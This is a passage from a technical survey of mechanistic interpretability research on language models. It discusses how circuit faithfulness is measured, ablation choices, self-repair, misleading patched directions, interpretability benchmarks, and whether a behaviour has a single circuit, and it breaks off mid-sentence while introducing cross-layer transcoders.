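Many studies measure faithfulness by dividing the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's. A perfect circuit scores 1, but scores can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores as far apart as 3.48 and 0.07 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences.

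### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Each kind of ablation gives the remaining components inputs that they never meet in normal use:

- **Zero ablation** removes the whole signal, including any constant part that later layers depend on.
- **Mean ablation** keeps the constant part, but the average may match no real input. If a component writes +1 when one name comes first and −1 when the other does, its mean is 0, a value it never writes.
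- **Resampling ablation** takes real values from another prompt, but the circuit then receives signals about two different sentences at once.

The replacement also determines which parts of the model's behavior the circuit has to account for. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. If every replacement prompt should also be completed with a name, the components that make the model output a name keep working even when they are outside the circuit. Zero ablation disables them, so a faithful circuit has to include them.

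A tiny Transformer made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights, shows that the circuit a test identifies can depend on the ablation method. The model calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling, which replaces a signal with its value from another prompt, therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary, but zeroing the connection breaks the program. One study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three automatic methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. A later analysis used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, and versions of the same methods that ablated single connections recovered it perfectly.

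Besides the replacement value, researchers choose the size of the nodes, whether to replace whole outputs or single connections, which token positions to change, and whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, inside or outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. For the indirect object circuit, the original score of 87% came from replacing whole head outputs with means. Replacing single connections at the circuit's token positions gave a median score well above 100%, even though this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score.

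A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

### Strict tests of published circuits

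*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces three statistical tests for circuits. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often across prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks that the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and checks that removing any of the circuit's own connections has a larger effect than removing an added one.

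The tests covered six circuits. Two were from compiled Tracr models. The other four were for indirect object identification, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting argument names in Python documentation (Docstring), and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73 (Greater-Than).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
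| Both compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because the test measures how often the circuit does worse than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that always fell short by a hundredth of a logit would fail. The minimality result is stronger evidence, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Researchers had still clearly found something real, since both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the full model.

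### Self-repair

Later components can also make up for an ablation, an effect known as self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. They suspected that this was a result of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that attention layers also compensate for one another in models trained without dropout.

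Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has offset the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It usually offset only part of the lost contribution, and it varied so much between tokens that ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct logit.

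Perhaps 30% of this repair came from layer normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

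With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its function. At S/S′ = 1.04, the logit would instead rise by 0.08.

Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the two negative name mover heads account for 39% of the repair after the name movers are ablated. These heads usually lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, so they lower it less when the name movers no longer promote it.

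A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a component, because other components can compensate for its loss. Comparing the effect with the component's direct contribution in the unaltered run can reveal some cases of compensation, and ablating the component together with its likely backups can reveal others.

### Misleading directions

Self-repair makes ablation miss components that matter, but patching can also suggest a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch direction v, a vector of length 1, from prompt A into prompt B, they change B's activation h_B to

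h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable v by training it until the patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Consider an activation with two coordinates, of which later layers read only the second. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is 0 on both prompts:

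1. Let h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2.
2. The projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41.
3. Adding 1.41 times v, which is (1, 1), to h_B gives (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes as if the patch had switched a feature, although neither prompt activates that coordinate. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find such a direction, which appeared to encode the position of the names, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect object circuit. They also found a direction for the same information that the model does appear to use, and confirmed this with further experiments on the mechanism.

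To detect misleading directions, Makelov et al. remove the part of a direction v that doesn't affect later layers and patch with what is left. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check also rejects good directions. Their example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units with values x, 0 and x and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The third unit clearly carries the signal, since patching it from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part raises the output to only 1.8.

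The counterexample depends on leaving that vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. The output is then 5, the full effect, although they say that rescaling makes the problem worse. But the rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction in this network, so the example doesn't show that the check works either.

Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the directions in MLP layers changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They also reject the word "illusion", because the directions are facts about the network's geometry. Still, the two-coordinate example shows that a successful patch does not establish what the model does on its own. Researchers who patch a direction need to check that the parts of it that affect the output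 also vary on ordinary prompts.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

An imperfect score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing circuits of equal size, so that a circuit couldn't score higher just by including more of the model. They used four tasks in language models (indirect object identification, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion) and ten in small models with known mechanisms.

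They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL formula. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, they measured how often the circuit's answer was a later year. They used this held-out score as the standard for judging faithfulness, and counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score had the lower held-out score.

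The first experiment used circuits made by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a known circuit with others. No search method was involved, so any misranking was due to the evaluation. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of circuit pairs on the four language-model tasks. Zero ablation was much worse on some tasks. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness preferred scored on average 25.5 percentage points lower on the reference measure.

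The second experiment used circuits from four automatic discovery methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask over all connections. The table shows how often ranking by faithfulness put two circuits from the same method in the wrong order on the language-model tasks. The average loss in held-out score is in brackets.

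| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses under resampling are small. Each circuit ran on every held-out prompt with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Many of the errors are choices between nearly tied circuits, and some probably reflect chance differences between the two sets of prompts. In the first experiment, faithfulness under resampling misranked 2,879 of 50,535 pairs of circuits on the language-model tasks, but only 333 of those errors, less than 1% of all pairs, led to a loss of five points or more. Under zero ablation, errors that large occurred in 10,607 pairs, or about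 21%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion, in which a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement signals, not because it reproduces the model's computation. To test this, they selected 100 pairs, each with a gap of at least half a point, that faithfulness misranked in the same way on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination reversed the error on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

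This is good evidence that the replacement signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they caused the original errors, because a search over 50 combinations has many chances to succeed and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help settle this. If the search reversed those rankings nearly as often, the result would show only that the rankings are fragile.

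The held-out score has a similar weakness. A circuit can't run unless something replaces the missing signals, and the held-out score also uses resampling to replace them. When faithfulness uses resampling too, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. Their disagreement on 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs is therefore between two reasonable measures, and it doesn't show that either one identifies the true mechanism. When faithfulness uses zero ablation, the held-out score is biased towards resampling, which may explain part of the rise to 53.4%.

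Geng and colleagues defend measuring a circuit by how often it matches the model's answers. Known mechanisms score 97% to 100% on this measure, and scores generally fall as the researchers replace more of a known circuit. On Docstring, however, the published circuit scores only 34%, and several automatic methods did better. Either that circuit is poor or the measure is inaccurate for it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

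A test of faithfulness that doesn't use ablation would have to check a prediction about the intact model. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small. They repeated the second name in the prompt, and the model made the errors that their circuit implied. Such tests are harder to automate than ablation, and people could sometimes guess the result without knowing the circuit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own example.

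### Poor scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can still be very unfaithful on some prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object identification circuit had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts, and were concerned that it matched the model on average only because errors in both directions cancelled out.

In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argued that most of these extremes come from dividing by a number close to zero. They define a circuit's unfaithfulness as

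U = |1 − (circuit's effect ÷ full model's effect)|

where the effect is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Suppose the circuit overshoots the full model by 0.2 on two prompts. If the full model's effect is 0.8, U is 0.25. If it is 0.01, U is 20, although the circuit's error is the same size.

The poor scores persisted even with a separate circuit for each prompt, which suggests that missing connections did not cause them. On one subject-verb agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Across prompts, unfaithfulness was highest where the full model's effect was smallest, although the raw error tended to be larger where the effect was large.

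Wu, Tonin and Cevher also explain why weak prompts do badly even for the size of their effect. As the effect grows from one prompt to another, the contributions of the most important connections grow much more than those of the minor ones. Minor connections therefore account for a larger share of a small effect, and a small circuit leaves them out.

The argument explains the extreme scores, but errors on weak prompts can still matter. When the model barely prefers one answer, an error of 0.2 can reverse the preference. Studies should report the raw error and how often the answer changes, along with the ratio.

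### Benchmarks and better tests

On a model with a known mechanism, researchers can check a circuit against the right answer. InterpBench provides Transformers whose circuits are specified in advance, and Geng and colleagues took their ten small models from it. Even there, the answer depends on how researchers draw the graph. In one task, the listed circuit has 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce what the benchmark's own version of the circuit computes. Researchers can use InterpBench to find methods that fail on mechanisms someone could write down in advance, but a method that passes may still fail on what a large model has learned from text. In the discovery experiment, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs on the language-model tasks under resampling, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench.

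The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods on four tasks and five models. One track scores circuits by their faithfulness across a range of sizes, so that a method can't do well by picking one favourable size. Methods that estimate effects from gradients or train a mask did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well in a competition based on the benchmark. Because the benchmark's circuit track measures faithfulness, a high rank means that a method finds circuits that survive ablation, and the problems described above still apply.

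The other track tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the position of a name, by changing it and checking that the output changes as predicted. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which agrees with the case for neurons. Distributed alignment search did best, but it had an advantage because its training uses the same kind of intervention as the test.

Several groups are trying harder tests. Geng and colleagues cite work on adversarial circuit evaluation, which searches for the inputs on which a published circuit differs most from its model. This could expose failures that don't show up in an average, though it needs a score that doesn't become very large when the model's effect is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose giving a circuit the worst score of any larger circuit found by the same method, so that a lucky result at one size doesn't count. Barez and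 colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims, and still list evaluation among the field's open problems.

The simplest improvement is to test circuits on prompts unlike those used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found on indirect object prompts with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on two-person prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, and that the groups shared almost no connections. A high score on one set of templates is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the same task when it is worded differently.

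## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

If GPT-2 small's circuit for a task changes with the sentence template, it may be a mistake to look for "the" circuit at all. Much of the research assumes that a model has one mechanism for each task and that a good enough method will find it. Chen and colleagues call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold:

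- Only one small subgraph can reproduce the behaviour.
- The model follows only one algorithm, even if several subgraphs can carry out its steps.
- At a given level of detail, only one description fits what the model does.

If two chains of attention heads find and discard the repeated name in the same way, the model has two subgraphs but one algorithm. If one chain instead counts how often each name occurs, while the other tracks where the repeated name first appeared, the model has two algorithms. "The model discards the repeated name" still describes both chains, so whether they count as different depends on how detailed the description is.

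### Two subgraphs that share 4% of their edges

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for a second subgraph for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by penalizing any overlap with the first:

1. They gave every edge e a trainable number l_e. A logistic function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that determines how likely the search is to keep the edge.
2. They trained these numbers, leaving the model's own weights alone, until the kept edges could pick the right name with everything else set to zero. Other penalties discouraged large subgraphs and subgraphs whose removal left the model able to do the task.
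3. They called the result R and searched again, with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

The search found subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in their union. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues describe the observed overlap as close to chance.

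Repeating the search gave 20 subgraphs with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 appeared in all 20. But random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and the 11 edges scored above 90% on their own, so the subgraphs do share a small core.

Within this core, the researchers found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy alone. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the full model, the head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to. With only its values connected, the head has the same key at every position, so it averages over the whole prompt. "John" appears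 twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the score of "John" more. The three edges may therefore solve the task by counting names, a method the full model need not use.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. Removing one edge is enough to break the path, so the damage from removing a second must involve other routes through the same components.

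When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from the subgraphs they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they ran a new search that excluded the edges, they found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80%. They could find accurate subgraphs without these edges only by treating the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, which makes each task easier. If "Mary" always comes first and is always the right answer, a subgraph can succeed by naming whoever comes first, without detecting a repetition.

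Zero ablation also accounts for much of the low overlap. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other search methods, ACDC and edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges. They changed only the order in which ACDC examined the heads in a layer, or the random seed for edge pruning.

| Method | Replacement values | What the search preserves | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share |
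|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Zero | All token probabilities | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | Resampled | All token probabilities | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge pruning | Resampled | The right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge pruning | Resampled | All token probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |

With resampling, ACDC's circuits were much smaller and shared a much larger fraction of their edges. The shared fraction also rose when edge pruning had to preserve the whole output distribution, but most edges still changed between runs. The evidence against a unique subgraph is therefore strong, but the near-total lack of overlap depends on a test that cuts off most of the model and checks only two names.

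### Different subgraphs, same computation

Two subgraphs with few edges in common may still run the same algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026). The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and should predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

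In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their edges on average. Repeated extractions from a single band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from the extraction process rather than from differences between bands.

To check whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only the shared edges were used.

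The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied signal at least 94% of the time. This shows that prompts in different bands produce interchangeable signals by the time the model outputs its answer, but earlier steps could still differ. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small Transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

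There is good evidence that copying uses one algorithm with many possible subgraphs, but few people would expect a model to copy rare and common words by different methods. Chen and colleagues' subgraphs need similar tests, because two subgraphs can both give the right answer every time and still use different algorithms.

The level of detail also matters, because a study that lists heads and MLP layers may report one stable circuit where a study of the connections between them (edges) finds many. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions gave only 12% accuracy, but keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised accuracy by 85 points. Chen and colleagues likewise found that circuits overlapped much more in their components than in their edges.

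Deciding whether two algorithms are the same requires a definition of equivalence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models have equivalent interpretations without writing down either algorithm, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants and 1 if the two models can't be distinguished this way.

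The researchers calibrated the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 for pairs of GPT-2 models and 0.92 for pairs of Pythia models.

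These results fit what earlier studies found by hand. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so the score could depend on which circuit the researcher starts from if several pass. Sun and Toneva also argue that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of abstraction. The score of 0.43 illustrates this, because the four sorting algorithms are the same at one level and different at another.

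### Arguments that explanations cannot be unique

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that circuits with little overlap must exist. If there are more subgraphs than distinguishable outputs, at least two subgraphs must give nearly the same outputs. Their condition is

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

The left side is the number of ways to keep s of E removable parts. On the right, B is the largest effect one part can have on an output, δ is the difference researchers are willing to ignore, and D is the number of outputs they record. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts (12 heads and one MLP layer in each of 12 layers), which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ subgraphs of any one size. If researchers record one logit difference per prompt and can distinguish 100 values of it, 23 prompts have 10⁴⁶ possible results. That is more than the number of subgraphs, so the argument no longer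 guarantees a match.

A graph with 32,500 edges allows many more subgraphs, but two other premises of Chen and colleagues' proof are doubtful. The proof assumes that the effects of removing parts add up, which is unlikely when the search removes more than 95% of the edges. It also assumes that the two subgraphs agree with the full model, although the counting shows only that they agree with each other. Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their proof.

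Méloux, Portet and colleagues (February 2025) took a more direct approach in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and counted every explanation of a very small network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even this function can be computed by several algorithms, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

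They found 85 subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. This search found 159 perfect matches. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled subgraphs from 38 to 910,000.

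However, XOR has only four distinct inputs, which gives researchers few chances to tell two explanations apart. The test for subgraphs also required only the right outputs, so a subgraph with idle neurons could count as another explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no further significant drop after four gates. Large language models are much wider and trained on far more varied behaviour, so the toy results do not predict how many explanations these models have. The study does establish that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers can check every possibility.

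The other argument concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind many tests of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a test with these steps:

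1. Choose an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and let some of these coordinates stand for a variable, such as which name is repeated.
2. Run the network on prompts A and B, and replace those coordinates for A with their values for B.
3. Use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into ordinary activations, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives for A when its variable has the value from B.

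Distributed alignment search is this test with a linear φ. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, language models with random parameters scored 100% on the test for an indirect object identification algorithm, even though they can't do the task.

A flexible φ can work like a lookup table. If each prompt produces a different activation vector, φ can identify the prompt. Step 2 usually creates a combination of coordinates that no prompt produces, and the inverse of φ can map it to any activation that leads to the required output. The argument therefore requires that different inputs have different activations and that every output has at least one activation that leads to it. Both conditions are plausible for a wide layer. Researchers should instead reject the premise that φ may be arbitrarily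 complex, because a complex φ can itself perform computation that they attribute to the network.

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the result, but it could miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. They found, however, that the functions needed to reach a perfect score became less complex as Pythia models trained. The complexity of φ may therefore be evidence too, and studies should report it with the score.

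### Prompts and analysis choices

Several subgraphs can implement the same algorithm, and one circuit can also combine several algorithms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that mixed addition problems with questions such as which object is in box D. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. Its faithfulness scores alone would not have shown that it contained two mechanisms.

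The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of the prompts and tested whether the circuit from each variant worked on the other, using 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

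The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The proportion of shared edges is a poor guide here as well, since its median was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

The researchers propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven of the clearest cases, the grouping put the two variants in different groups. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

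Researchers' choices can change a circuit even more than the prompts do. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits are stable enough to serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, running 15,840 combinations of published settings for the search method, ablation, score, circuit size and prompts. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour lies and how widely it is spread.

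Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that late layers were. Using the same score throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about location alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

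Mahale also argues against the idea that such circuits are interchangeable, because pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy across circuit sizes ranged from 51% to 95%, so many circuits probably did little better than guessing. Circuits that follow the same algorithm could also fail on different prompts because they lack different parts. The low kappa shows that the circuits are not interchangeable in practice, but it is weak evidence that they follow different algorithms.

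An apparently trivial choice, such as how to break ties, can also create agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained Transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the software had chosen among them by their position in a list. Breaking the ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028.

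Other conclusions were more stable. When Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the relative size of their circuits, the order stayed the same across repeated extractions and different ways of representing attention heads. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the pruning threshold, how ties are broken, a random baseline and the level at which circuits are compared.

### Three explanations of the same networks

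Choosing between explanations is hard even when researchers can inspect an entire model. Between 2023 and 2024, three teams explained small networks trained to multiply elements of a group, a set with a multiplication rule that follows certain laws. One such group is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where multiplying two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks represent each element a as a matrix ρ(a), multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and score each possible answer c by

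trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer.

Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. In their account, neurons respond to which cosets the two inputs belong to, and the network combines this information to compute the product. The earlier evidence could not rule this out, because the entries of such matrices can express any function on a group, including functions that depend only on cosets.

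In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues revised both accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure that the earlier teams had missed and used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. They described real patterns, but not enough of the computation to show why the network gets the right answer.

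### What researchers can claim when several circuits pass

When several circuits pass the same test, researchers can claim that each is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested prompts with the chosen replacement values. They should also report which edges recur across repeated extractions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. To claim that the model uses a particular circuit, they need evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

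Size is a weak basis for choosing between circuits because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. A better test is to find prompts on which the candidates disagree and compare their predictions with the intact model's. For example, a circuit that always outputs the first name and one that discards the repeated name both complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If "Mary" and "John" swap places in the first clause, the first circuit outputs "John" and the second still outputs "Mary".

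For tests based on causal abstraction, researchers could limit the complexity of φ in advance and require a trained network to score much better than one with random parameters. A proof like the one Wilson Wu and colleagues produced is a stronger constraint, because an explanation that leaves out too much will not give a useful bound. However, their networks had only one hidden layer.

If several circuits still pass the tests, researchers can publish a description that fits all of them, such as "the model discards the repeated name". That may be enough to predict the model's answers, but not to remove a behaviour, because disabling one circuit may leave another that still produces it.

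## Replacement models and whether they compute as the original does

The circuits described so far consist of parts of the model itself, such as attention heads, neurons and the edges between them. Some researchers instead trace circuits in a replacement model, a second network that they train to imitate part of the original using units that are easier to describe. Their findings directly describe only the replacement model, so they also need evidence that the original works the same way.

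Replacement models also replace a model's neurons because sparse autoencoder features are hard to connect. Suppose one feature represents Texas before an MLP layer and another represents Austin after it. Thousands of neurons lie between them, each applying a nonlinear function to a mixture of features, so the effect of one feature on the other changes from input to input. Replacing the neurons makes the connections between features simple products.

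### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) rated 41 of 50 transcoder features as interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 for an autoencoder.

As in an autoencoder, each feature has an encoder vector, which determines the feature's strength, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to that strength. Suppose a feature has strength 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with a later feature's encoder vector. The first feature then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the later feature's input through the residual stream. The factor 0.5 is the same on every prompt.

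Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

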